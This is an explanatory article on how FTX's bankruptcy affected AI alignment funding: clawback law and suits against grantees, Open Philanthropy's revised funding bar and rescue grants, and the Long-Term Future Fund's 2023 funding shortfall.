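When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property becomes an estate, which managers run for the benefit of everyone the company owes. Money the company gave away shortly before failing leaves less for them, so US law allows the estate to cancel some earlier payments and recover the money, a process known as a clawback. Three rules mattered for FTX's grants. The dates below assume that FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

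| Rule | How far back it reaches | Earliest payment covered | What the estate must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (section 547 of the Bankruptcy Code) | 90 days, longer for insiders | 13 August 2022 | An insolvent company paid an existing debt and so favoured one creditor over others |
| Fraudulent transfer (section 548) | Two years | 11 November 2020 | The company meant to defraud its creditors, or was insolvent and got too little in return |
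| State fraudulent-transfer law (through section 544) | Generally four years in Delaware | 11 November 2018 | Nearly the same as section 548 |

The two-year rule covers everything the Future Fund ever paid, because the Fund was less than nine months old when it stopped. Howcroft's report mentioned only the 90-day rule, so a grantee paid in the spring of 2022 might have concluded from it that their money was safe. The estate used the rules together in a complaint over payments made in the last 90 days, relying on sections 547, 548 and 544 and on the Delaware statute (FTX, 2023).

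The preference rule is a poor fit for most grants. It prevents a failing company from paying one supplier's old invoices in full while the other suppliers get almost nothing, but a charity that receives a gift is not usually a creditor.

A gift fits the fraudulent-transfer rules much better. Suppose an insolvent company spends $10,000 on computers. Its creditors are no worse off, because the estate can sell the computers. If the company gives $10,000 to a mathematician instead, the estate has nothing to sell and the creditors have lost $10,000. This is called constructive fraud. To prove it, the estate has to show only that the company was insolvent, or in similar financial trouble, and did not receive "reasonably equivalent value". It does not have to show that anybody behaved dishonestly. Actual fraud, the other kind, depends on what the company's leaders intended. Neither kind requires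 the recipient to have done anything wrong.

Section 548(c) gives recipients a defence if they acted in good faith and gave the company value in return. A Delaware bankruptcy court confirmed in June 2025 that good faith alone is not enough, according to a case summary in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 548(c)*. A grantee could argue that FTX wanted alignment research and got what it paid for. But courts usually ask what creditors gained from the exchange, and creditors cannot sell theoretical results such as a theorem about regret bounds.

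Congress created an exemption for charitable gifts in 1998, but it was little help here. It protects gifts from individuals, usually up to 15% of their yearly income, but not gifts from companies. It also does not protect against a claim of actual fraud under section 548.

Having spent the money is not a defence either. The estate can also recover a payment from whoever received it next, unless that person gave value in good faith and did not know the payment could be cancelled. A doctoral student paid a normal salary out of a university's grant would probably be protected, because the student gave the university work in return, but an independent researcher who received a grant directly from FTX would not. Researchers without an institution were therefore also the most exposed legally, though their grants were usually small.

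### A court tests the rules on an AI nonprofit

Grantees could also argue that their money had come from the FTX Foundation, which was not among the bankrupt companies. An estate can normally recover only payments of the bankrupt companies' own property. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware addressed this argument on 27 February 2026 in its *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. The case concerned the Goodly Institute, a nonprofit working on AI, which had received $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 that October.

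Goodly asked the court to dismiss the claims before trial, but Chief Judge Karen Owens allowed the fraudulent-transfer claims to continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. According to the complaint, the money went from the bankrupt companies through the Foundation to Goodly on the same day, and the same small group of people controlled both the companies and the Foundation. If so, the court could treat the money as having belonged to the companies all along.

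Goodly also argued that its grants had nothing to do with the fraud at FTX. Owens found it sufficient that donations had allegedly given Bankman-Fried and his colleagues a good name, which helped to hide the fraud and attract further investment. That reasoning could apply to nearly every grant the Foundation made, including those for alignment theory.

Owens dismissed a separate claim of unjust enrichment, which held that it would be unfair for Goodly to keep the money, because the complaint did not allege that Goodly had known about the fraud or done anything wrong. She gave the trust 30 days to ask to amend the claim. The lack of such allegations did not defeat the fraudulent transfer claims, but Goodly may still win on those because the trust has yet to prove what it alleged.

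### What the estate asked for and collected

As a first step, the estate announced on 5 February 2023 that it was sending confidential messages to politicians, political funds and other recipients of contributions from FTX and its leaders, asking them to return the money by the end of the month (Schwartz, 2023). It said it might sue those who refused. The announcement did not mention the Future Fund, so grantees were unsure whether it applied to them.

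Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million from the Fund had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023. Many planned to wait, he said, and FTX had two years from its bankruptcy filing to bring claims against them. A student with a grant of more than $150,000 was already trying to return the money. The student believed, based on the numbers in online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000.

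Waiting to learn whether a grant would have to be repaid was itself a hardship for people living on one. For example, a researcher with $60,000 left for a year of work could spend it and risk owing $60,000 a year later with no way to repay it, or set it aside and need another income at once. A cautious researcher might have stopped work without ever receiving a demand for repayment.

The best overall account of the recoveries comes from an independent examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in March 2024. Open Philanthropy's legal team, which followed the case, quoted the examiner's findings. The examiner found that the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had started with the largest. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. For the smallest donations, they had concluded that further action would probably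 cost more than it recovered.

Most recipients had apparently returned nothing by then, since 50 nonprofits is a small number compared with 1,200 donations, even if some nonprofits had received several. Open Phil's lawyers knew of many grantees who had received clawback letters over grants of less than $50,000, but did not know the smallest grant the estate would pursue. Partners at the estate's law firm charged around $2,000 an hour, so a $20,000 student grant would have paid for about ten hours of a partner's time. But a letter costs far less than a lawsuit, and a student with no lawyer might well pay after receiving a letter.

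A large part of the $70 million probably came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the United States and Britain that housed projects including the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds. They agreed to pay about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. When the American charity asked the court to approve the deal, Habryka noted in *Habryka's quick takes* that its share was $22.5 million. About $750,000 of that share related to grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. Effective Ventures said that it had already secured the money and would not use new donations or ask its projects to contribute. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If he was right, the settlement cost the projects nothing, but it used money that the field's largest funder could have spent on something else.

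### ARC gives its grant back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit working on eliciting latent knowledge, decided to return its $1.25 million grant before it knew whether it had to. ARC said the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It would set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly. ARC reserved the right to reconsider if something unexpected happened, such as customers getting all their money back.

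ARC called its own decision particularly straightforward because most of the grant was unspent and other supporters were willing to replace it. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started and could not easily raise more. Many of the Fund's grantees were in that position, since the Fund had set out to pay for new projects. A theorist who had left a job for a one-year grant and was eight months into it could agree with ARC's principle but be unable to follow its example.

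ARC returned the grant in 2024, after deducting its legal and administrative expenses. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, returned all its FTX funds after settlement talks with the estate.

### Lightcone is sued for money it had spent

Lightcone received about $4 million in grants from FTX during 2022, mostly for its office space, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and had spent nearly all of it by November. FTX had also paid an escrow deposit for a property purchase, which was due back around the time of the bankruptcy. Lightcone operated at that time under the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that handled its finances.

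Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had not trusted Bankman-Fried. In a comment under the letter by Beckstead and colleagues, he said he had warned people about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, though nobody he talked to had expected wide-scale fraud. He took the grants partly because he thought they would come with more freedom. He also reasoned that every dollar from FTX would free another funder's dollar for use elsewhere.

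Lightcone offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash to settle. The estate refused, and on 13 May 2024 it sued CFAR, Lightcone and a related property company. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists section 548, the fraudulent-transfer rule, as the basis of the suit. The estate wanted roughly $5 million (Lever, 2024, *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*). In July, CFAR asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*).

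The parties settled before the end of November 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure returned about half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees. It had already done the work that the funding paid for, so it had to find new money equal to about 65% of the original amount. Habryka wrote that he had spent most of his energy in the previous year on the legal defence.

Jaan Tallinn and a company associated with the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. Tallinn treated this partly as an advance on future grants. He expected to pay only half of any grants his advisers recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. FTX's grants had spared other funders the cost of Lightcone's work in 2022, but two years later one of those funders was helping to pay for it, so Habryka's original reasoning had partly failed.

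### Customers get their dollars back

The estate recovered far more than expected in November 2022 because crypto prices rose, its managers found missing assets, and it sold FTX's stake in Anthropic for more than $880 million. A judge approved its repayment plan in October 2024. The plan would pay 98% of non-government creditors at least 118% of their claims in cash (Ross, *The FTX saga is finally coming to an end*). Payments began in February 2025 with $1.2 billion for customers with claims under $50,000 (McGrath, 2025, *Defunct crypto exchange FTX begins to repay customers*). Total payments could reach $16.5 billion.

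The $70 million from nonprofits is about 0.4% of that sum. It made almost no difference to customers, but repaying a grant in full could have closed a small research group. Some grantees therefore argued that they should not have to pay. They pointed out that pursuing small sums was expensive, and that because customers were already on course for full repayment, extra money might go to government penalties. Another argument was that someone who returns a cancelled payment can sometimes become a creditor for the same amount, so if the estate was paying creditors in full, it would collect the money only to hand it back.

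The technical argument is the least reliable of these, because a recipient who gave FTX nothing in return may have no valid claim as a creditor, and a settlement may require giving up any claim. The argument from cost is stronger, and the estate's lawyers accepted it for the smallest donations.

Customers may also not have been made whole. The plan valued their holdings at the prices of 11 November 2022, so a customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $17,000. A 118% payout on that claim is about $20,000, but by February 2025 a bitcoin cost $96,000. Customers who had wanted to hold bitcoin had still lost most of what they would have had, which gives some support to ARC's view that the money was morally theirs. It does not settle whether a student who had already spent a $15,000 grant should have repaid it, because the sacrifice would have been large for the student and the benefit to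 any one customer too small to notice.

### The legal position in late 2026

The two-year period for bringing clawback suits ended in November 2024. The estate filed more than thirty suits in the last few days of that period, including several against nonprofits and political committees, according to White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry. The suit against Goodly was one of these, filed three days before the second anniversary of the bankruptcy.

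The estate and the trust that succeeded it have since abandoned some of their larger claims. In July 2025 FTX agreed to drop six suits over about $28.75 million in political donations (Wittenberg, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*, 2025). In June 2026 the trust dropped a $1.15 billion suit against a bitcoin mining company "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring those claims again (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital*, 2026). None of these suits involved research grants, and plaintiffs may drop a suit because of a private settlement or weak evidence, so these withdrawals do not show that the claims against nonprofits were unsound.

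The estate probably can't bring a new clawback suit against a Future Fund grantee it had not sued by November 2024, unless the grantee agreed to extend the deadline during settlement talks. For researchers who kept small grants, the legal risk mostly ended after about two years. The Goodly ruling matters mainly to the few nonprofits still in court and to anyone who accepts a large gift from a company that later turns out to have been insolvent.

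## How did Open Philanthropy decide what to rescue?

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, so the bankruptcy cost it nothing directly. But it was now by far the largest remaining funder of work on AI risk, and the Future Fund's grantees were about to ask it for money when it had less to give. Its assets had roughly halved in 2022, largely because Meta shares, which Dustin Moskovitz still held, had fallen. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that it had recovered about half of that loss by March 2024.

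### The pause of November 2022

Within days of FTX's failure, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, announced a pause on most new "longtermist" commitments, a category that covered its spending on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism movement. Karnofsky wanted time to set a new funding bar, the lowest expected value at which staff would still approve a grant. Staff honoured existing commitments and could still make urgent grants, especially small ones, that looked very likely to clear the new bar. Open calls continued to accept applications, but staff mostly stopped assessing them.

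Berger later explained that the bar had to rise because Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars in areas they both supported. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for those areas fell by more than half. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done by a field's total funding X grows like log X, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/X. If X halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. A grant that had seemed just worth making was now competing with much better projects that had lost their other funder.

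The old bar had therefore depended on a forecast of FTX's wealth. Berger's example is Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped buy when money for the field seemed abundant. The purchase would not have cleared the new bar, and Open Philanthropy later asked the owners to sell the venue.

### A form for stranded grantees

On 16 November, with the pause still in force, Open Philanthropy opened an application form for people affected by the Fund's collapse. Grantees could apply if the Fund had not paid everything it promised, or if it had paid and they wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. People with less direct losses could also apply, such as a researcher expecting a small grant from an organisation that was waiting for FTX money.

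Open Philanthropy staff said they would apply the same standard as in their other long-term programs, with some weight for stability and continuity. The Future Fund's earlier approval did not entitle applicants to replacement funding, and staff warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction of them. They aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases, but said it could take longer while the funding bar was unsettled.

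The form was short. One applicant recalled that it asked for the material already sent to the Future Fund and told people not to write anything new. That would have helped someone with a full proposal from the open call, but was probably less useful to a researcher whose regrantor had made the case for them.

One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee to cover clawbacks, which might cost little and would let people spend their grants without fear. A staff member said Open Philanthropy did not expect to, "for various reasons". Another reader suggested a likely reason: if the estate knew that a rich funder would pay, it would have more reason to sue and less reason to settle cheaply. Replacing a grant outright is also expensive, because the funder pays the full amount even if no clawback happens.

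Open Philanthropy had very few people to read the technical applications. Nick Beckstead had run its technical AI safety program before he led the Future Fund. He and two colleagues left the program in 2021, and for a while nobody was in overall charge of it. Ajeya Cotra, until then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, began making grants in autumn 2022. Cotra (2023) recalled in *New roles on my team* that she was soon working full time on "FTXFF bailout grants", until about late January. Most of her applicants were academics with research groups. The rescue also delayed some new grants, because it left her no time to follow up with other academics whom a colleague in the field had recommended.

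### How the new bar worked

The pause ended around the turn of the year, and Karnofsky explained the new bar on 30 January 2023. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, called the exercise "very messy" and pragmatic. It went roughly like this:

1. Each team leader ranked the grants their team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and the exercise also covered a number of grants by FTX-associated funders.
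2. Where extra money for a project would do less good than the first payment, the rankers sometimes split the grant. The first $1 million might rank well above the second.
3. Staff estimated how much they could spend each year if the capital was to last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that long-term causes would get 30–50% of everything Open Philanthropy had.
4. They divided the ranked list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and added up the cost of funding everything down to tier 2, then tier 3, and so on.
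5. They compared those totals with the spending estimate and chose a cut-off, relying heavily on intuition.

Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants could also go ahead under some conditions, mainly that they were quick to investigate and did not require a commitment of years.

The ranking rule was slightly ambiguous, which could have mattered to theorists. Karnofsky first described it as comparing two grants and choosing the one you would make if you could make only one. Under that rule, a $5 million grant to a laboratory can beat a $50,000 grant to a mathematician even if the mathematician does slightly more good per dollar. He later decided that impact per dollar was the better rule, and suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway.

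The spending estimate in step 3 is a standard annuity calculation. If capital earns a return r after inflation and has to last n years, the amount to spend each year, as a share of the starting capital, is

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

With a 5% return, this gives the figures Karnofsky used, about 8% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50 years. The long horizon therefore made less difference than it might seem. He also said spending under the new policy could roughly double before reaching the 20-year rate.

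A small invented example shows how the bar can rise while spending stays level. Suppose a fund has $50 million and, unlike Open Philanthropy, spends right up to the 20-year rate. That is $4 million a year, or $6 million over 18 months. It made $6 million of grants in the last 18 months, and a second funder, now bankrupt, made another $4 million. The fund ranks them all together:

| Tier | Grant | Original funder | Amount | Running total |
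|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory, first part | Surviving fund | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| 2 | Policy institute | Surviving fund | $1.5M | $2.5M |
| 3 | Mathematician | Bankrupt funder | $0.1M | $2.6M |
| 3 | University group | Bankrupt funder | $1.4M | $4.0M |
| 4 | Student program | Surviving fund | $0.5M | $4.5M |
| 5 | Laboratory, second part | Surviving fund | $1.5M | $6.0M |
| 6 | Conference venue | Surviving fund | $1.5M | $7.5M |
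| 6 | Essay prizes | Bankrupt funder | $2.5M | $10.0M |

The budget runs out at the end of tier 5. The fund still spends $6 million, but $1.5 million of it now goes to projects the other funder used to support, and the conference venue is no longer funded. Half of the fund's own past spending meets the bar for tier 4, and three-quarters meets the bar for tier 5.

The real figures were similar. By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's long-term grantmaking over the 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate. He excluded the FTX grants and gave no separate figure for them, so the share of the Future Fund's portfolio that Open Philanthropy thought worth saving is unknown.

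The percentages are also a poor guide to how individual researchers fared. Haydn Belfield, a reader who tried to reconstruct the list from public records, counted 142 grants worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up more than half of the money. One grant of $38.9 million, to a policy research centre in Washington, was about 17% of the total. Moving that grant across the cutoff would have changed the percentages more than moving dozens of personal grants. Another reader asked Karnofsky for separate figures for individuals and organisations, but he did not provide them.

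### What came of the form

Open Philanthropy has not published the number of people who applied through the form, the number it funded, or an overall total. Five months after the launch, a commenter on the announcement asked how many grants had resulted and got no reply.

The clearest result is a single entry of $753,162 for the career transitions of "a number of" affected grantees. If those grants averaged about $37,000, like the Long-Term Future Fund's, they would have supported around 20 people. A career transition can mean moving into new work as well as continuing existing work, so some of this money may have helped people leave alignment research. Open Philanthropy says that many other recipients, such as organisations, appear on separate pages. One of those pages is for Tom Goldstein's $350,000 grant at Maryland, which was to last three years.

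Those two entries add up to a minimum of $1.1 million. The true total is probably much higher, since Cotra is unlikely to have needed three months of full-time work to approve a handful of grants. Berger said only that Open Philanthropy had "stepped in to help some" of the affected organisations.

Neither entry is clearly for alignment theory. Open Philanthropy funded Lionel Levine's group at Cornell, but its description of the grant does not mention FTX. Its list of grants from around January 2023 also includes $80,000 for alignment research at the University of Toronto, $100,375 for the University of British Columbia and $19,231 for Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher. Any of these grants could have come through the form, and any could have been partly for theory, but the list does not show how the recipients applied or what topics they studied.

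Theorists were probably at a disadvantage in any case. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session that October, Cotra expected well over half the value of the technical projects she funded that year to come from evidence that models have dangerous capabilities and demonstrations of misalignment emerging in ordinary training. Both need experiments on trained models. She had not ruled theory out, and gave alignment theory as an example when she advertised for a subfield specialist. But that was almost a year after the collapse, and until that month she had been the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants.

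### Should other budgets have filled the gap?

Open Philanthropy could have paid for a larger rescue. Up to the end of 2022, about 70% of its funding had gone to global health, farm animal welfare and other causes outside its long-term portfolio, according to Berger. Some people in the effective altruism movement argued that it should spend much more on long-term work for a year or so. They reasoned that each extra dollar should achieve more than usual, because the researchers and their ideas were still available and already vetted. They also worried that fewer people would start ambitious projects if one funder's failure could ruin them.

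Others replied that FTX's approval did not show that a project was good. This was a fair point about regrants in particular, since the Fund's staff had mostly relied on the regrantor's judgement. Those who made this argument preferred to give people about three months of support while they found something else to do.

Several readers also objected to the 20-to-50-year horizon, asking why a funder that took AI risk seriously would make its money last that long when transformative AI might arrive much sooner. By the formula above, spending the capital over 10 years would allow about 13% a year instead of 8%, and spending it over five would allow 23%.

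Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that Open Philanthropy might need extra capital in a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to fund. He thought even a 10–25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to save. He accepted that faster spending would make sense if the grants below the funding bar were good enough, but he had looked at them and did not think they were.

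Outsiders could not check that judgement because Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers. Several readers asked it to, partly so that other donors could fund projects that had narrowly missed out. The heads of Lightcone and the research group Rethink Priorities offered to have their own ratings published. Opponents thought that people would read a tier as a verdict on a whole organisation and that staff would lose time to disputes. They may have been right about a full public list, but a private list for a few other funders would have avoided most of those problems. The Future Fund's former grantees needed other funders quickly.

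Open Philanthropy moved partway towards its critics on how to divide its budget. It kept the higher bar but planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. It also cut its donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, mostly in global health, to $100 million a year. Berger reported that grants for catastrophic risks had hardly grown in 2023 because the organisation had spent the year hiring. Those grants had increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff handling them had only doubled. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount in the first ten months of 2023, and thought it could at least double that with enough staff.

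This weakens the case for a bigger budget in 2023, since most of the extra money would have sat unspent until someone could assess the applications. It also suggests that the higher bar is only part of the reason theorists struggled. The two clearly theoretical grants on the Future Fund's list came to $1.7 million, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy had given to long-term causes in 18 months. Open Philanthropy could have replaced both without drawing on its health budget. It was short of expert time, and a $50,000 theory grant can take as long to assess as a $1 million one. Under the new rules, the need for a long investigation could be enough to rule out a tier 5 grant.

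Giving a few months' pay to every researcher the Fund had already approved would have taken far less of that attention. Open Philanthropy instead judged each case on its merits, which was better for finding the strongest projects but harder on people who needed money right away. Its technical budget grew later. Open Philanthropy put its technical safety grants at $40 million in 2024 and expected more than $130 million in 2025, but a one-year grant from 2022 would have run out long before then.

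## Why did the Long-Term Future Fund run short?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) ran short in the summer of 2023 because it was paying out about $1 million a month and donors were giving it far less. FTX's collapse had brought the fund more applicants and probably reduced its donations, but even in 2022 it had spent more than it received. The shortage mattered to independent researchers because they had few other places to apply. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal 2023), written by the fund's departing chair, describes the LTFF as the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker, where anyone could ask for money for any relevant project on any day of the year.

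### How the fund scored applications

Each application to the Long-Term Future Fund went to one fund manager, who investigated it and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which the fund published in August 2023, gave the current threshold as 2.9.

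The scores were precise only near the threshold. Managers were mainly deciding whether an application should pass, so they spent little time on whether an obviously good one deserved a 4 or a 5. A project with a score of 4 was not necessarily twice as valuable as one with a score of 2.

When a fund averages scores, a rising threshold is especially hard on projects that divide its managers. Suppose a theory project has one enthusiastic supporter and two lukewarm readers who each give it 1.5. The supporter would have to give these scores for the average to reach each threshold:

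| Threshold | Score needed from the supporter |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.9 | 5.7 |

Because the scale stops at 5, one manager's enthusiasm is not enough for a project to pass at the highest threshold. A safer project that all three managers rate at 3 always passes. Speculative research is more likely to divide managers because they have less evidence to judge it by. For example, Habryka had recommended Vanessa Kosoy's grant without finding anyone who could easily explain her work to him.

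The managers knew that consensus can weed out unusual projects. According to a later payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, their general policy was to lean towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. They thought one person's excitement was a better sign of a possible big success than mild approval from everyone.

Few people read each application. Most managers worked for the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week, alongside other jobs, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. In a public question session in September 2023, the manager Linchuan Zhang said that two or three people typically rated an application, while Habryka said that one manager evaluated the vast majority and the chair then checked the result. If the example above had only one lukewarm reader, the supporter would need to give a 4.3 to meet the highest threshold, which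 is possible. An unusual project's chances therefore depended partly on how many managers scored it.

### More applicants and a higher bar

The fund was growing long before FTX failed. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. It took applications in three rounds a year until Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with a form that was always open. Applications roughly doubled to 69 a month in 2022, then reached 90 a month in early 2023. Most of the increase since 2021 came before FTX went bankrupt.

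The managers raised the threshold to 2.5 at the end of 2022, before the fund itself was in trouble. They reasoned, much as Open Philanthropy had, that with less money available across the field, each remaining dollar should buy more. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming managers' scores had kept the same meaning.

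Even with the higher threshold, the LTFF spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, enough for one more month at that rate. The managers paused the lowest-rated 40% or so of grants above the threshold until they knew how much money was coming.

Of every 100 projects that would have received a grant in early 2022, roughly 72 would have passed the threshold of 2.5. If the fund then held back 40% of those, about 43 would have received money promptly. The actual figure for 2023 was probably different, because later applicants were stronger on average and Bergal expected to pay for several of the held grants eventually. Even so, a typical successful applicant from early 2022 could no longer count on a grant.

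In July 2023 an alignment researcher living on an LTFF grant wrote that for years grantmakers had been short of good people and projects, not money, and that this had reversed in only the past month or two. The researcher was relaying casual conversations with grantmakers, but the timing fits the LTFF's accounts. Its reserves had let it keep spending for about half a year after the bankruptcy.

### The gap in August 2023

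Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, appealed for donations in August. They calculated the LTFF's gap for the next six months as follows:

1. The fund wanted to make $1 million of grants a month, or $6 million, and to pay $200,000 towards EA Funds' running costs. That came to $6.2 million.
2. It expected about $700,000 from individual donors, judging by recent months.
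3. Open Philanthropy had promised to add $2 for every $1 donated, so those donations would bring in another $1.4 million, for a total of $2.1 million.
4. The fund would be $4.1 million short.

The appeal asked donors for about $2 million more than the fund already expected from them, because matching money from Open Philanthropy would cover the rest of the missing $4.1 million. Open Philanthropy had offered to match donations with up to $3.5 million, and the expected donations would use $1.4 million of that. The other $2.1 million would match the next $1.05 million from donors, bringing in $3.15 million altogether and leaving $950,000 for donors to cover without matching. In a separate announcement, EA Funds put the gap at $3.84 million because it left out running costs and assumed slightly higher donations.

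The size of the gap depended on which threshold the fund wanted to keep for approving grants. The $1 million monthly target was based on a threshold of 2.5. At 2.9, the fund would approve fewer grants and need less money, so it could always balance its budget by rejecting more applicants. The $4.1 million is the amount the managers wanted to spend but could not.

The fund's managers thought the lost opportunities were unusually good. Habryka wrote that the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just read a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, much more than the fund could afford. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful as $140 three months later. The managers were asking for donations, and Parikh called his numbers a gut impression, but because they expected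 plenty of money by December, they had little reason to exaggerate the urgency by that much.

One reader suggested paying applicants for three months at a time until the December donations arrived. Zhang replied that independent researchers already found one-year grants difficult. He expected that on three-month grants, many would spend much of their time looking for jobs and some would leave for universities or companies. Habryka had been using industry pay minus 30% as a guide for stipends. After FTX's collapse, he considered paying substantially less and accepting the loss of some talented people, but he had not decided. The fund regularly offered applicants less than they asked for, but Parikh said even a 20% cut often made a grant unattractive.

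The appeal worked, though slowly:

| Date | Raised from donors | Total with matching |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | about $1.1M | $3.3M |
| November 2023 | about $1.28M | $3.84M |
| 21 December 2023 | at least $1.75M | at least $5.25M |

By mid-September the fund could afford about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target. By Christmas donors had used up all of Open Philanthropy's offer, and the LTFF was within about $1 million of its $6.2 million goal. The money came too late for some applicants, because the funding threshold had peaked around September, when many researchers who had finished summer training programs were looking for their next few months of pay.

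### What caused the shortage

The fund received about $7.4 million in 2022, roughly 40% of it from Open Philanthropy, and paid out about $10 million. The table helps to separate the causes of the shortfall by comparing half of that income with what the managers expected for the six months from August 2023.

| Source | Half of 2022 income | Expected over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5M | $1.4M |
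| Everyone else | $2.2M | $0.7M |
| Total | $3.7M | $2.1M |

If income had stayed at the 2022 level, the LTFF would still have been $2.5 million short of its $6.2 million target. So around 60% of the gap existed because the managers wanted to spend much more than donors had given even in a good year. The other $1.6 million, around 40%, came from the drop in donations. These shares are approximate because donations tend to peak in December, and a forecast made from a few quiet months may have been too low.

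Nearly all the expected drop was among donors other than Open Philanthropy, and FTX's collapse directly explains part of it. About $750,000 of the settlement between Effective Ventures and the FTX estate related to FTX's grants for the LTFF. If the fund counted that money in its 2022 income, the loss of FTX as a donor accounts for about a quarter of the drop. The collapse also led many other organisations to ask the same donors for money. Zhang and Parikh thought this competition was probably the main reason donations fell.

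The fund's managers also blamed weak prices for technology shares and cryptocurrency, since many of the fund's supporters had made their money in those industries. This effect is hard to separate from FTX's collapse, which pushed crypto prices down. By August 2023 the markets had begun to recover, and the managers hoped that some donors would return.

Open Philanthropy's planned separation from the LTFF made the fund's income less certain but was not expected to reduce it much. The separation replaced a fixed grant with matching just as money ran low. With one month of reserves, the fund could no longer promise grants against a guaranteed payment and had to wait to see how much small donors would give. But the table shows that at the expected level of donations, Open Philanthropy would have given almost as much as before. At the limit of its offer, it would give $3.5 million in six months,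 more than it had given in all of 2022. The change added only about $200,000 to the fund's target, because Open Philanthropy had previously paid all of EA Funds' running costs.

The separation was also partly a response to FTX. After the Future Fund closed, Parikh and Open Philanthropy both wanted the field to have another grantmaker that was visibly independent, so that people running small projects would depend less on a single funder and feel freer to disagree with it. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reduce the risk that either organisation would damage the other's reputation. The chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, both worked at Open Philanthropy, and the plan required them to step down.

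Bergal's departure cannot have caused the shortage, because she was due to leave by October 2023 and the money had run low by July. But the shortage made her harder to replace. Zhang expected good candidates for chair to want some assurance that the fund would have enough money to be worth their time. The job was also demanding. Bergal had been assigning applications, tracking deadlines and checking other managers' decisions, and she thought her workload had become a bottleneck.

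The clearest new source of demand was SERI MATS, an eight-week program that paired aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Many participants applied to the LTFF for money to continue their projects afterwards. Habryka considered these applications better than usual and very urgent. The LTFF had helped create this demand by granting the program $316,000 in June 2022. Grantmakers then considered good people scarcer than money, but money had become scarcer by the time the researchers finished the program.

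FTX's collapse increased demand as well. Bergal said it had brought more applications and made each decision harder and more consequential, while at least one manager was overwhelmed by the aftermath. She did not estimate how many of the extra applicants had lost Future Fund money or had hoped for a regrant. The collapse was clearly the main reason the LTFF first raised its threshold, but only one of several reasons it ran short of cash the following summer. Even if FTX had survived, the LTFF would probably have had to cut its spending or find new donors eventually.

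### Who missed out

To show donors what their money would buy, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and calculated how far down the list each budget would reach. He and Zhang picked applications at random from each budget level, and Zhang altered and combined them into 20 fictional grants to protect the applicants. The table gives one or two grants from each level, none of which the fund could afford at the level above.

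| Money raised in six months | Matching threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a graduate in theoretical computer science to study how advanced models fail |
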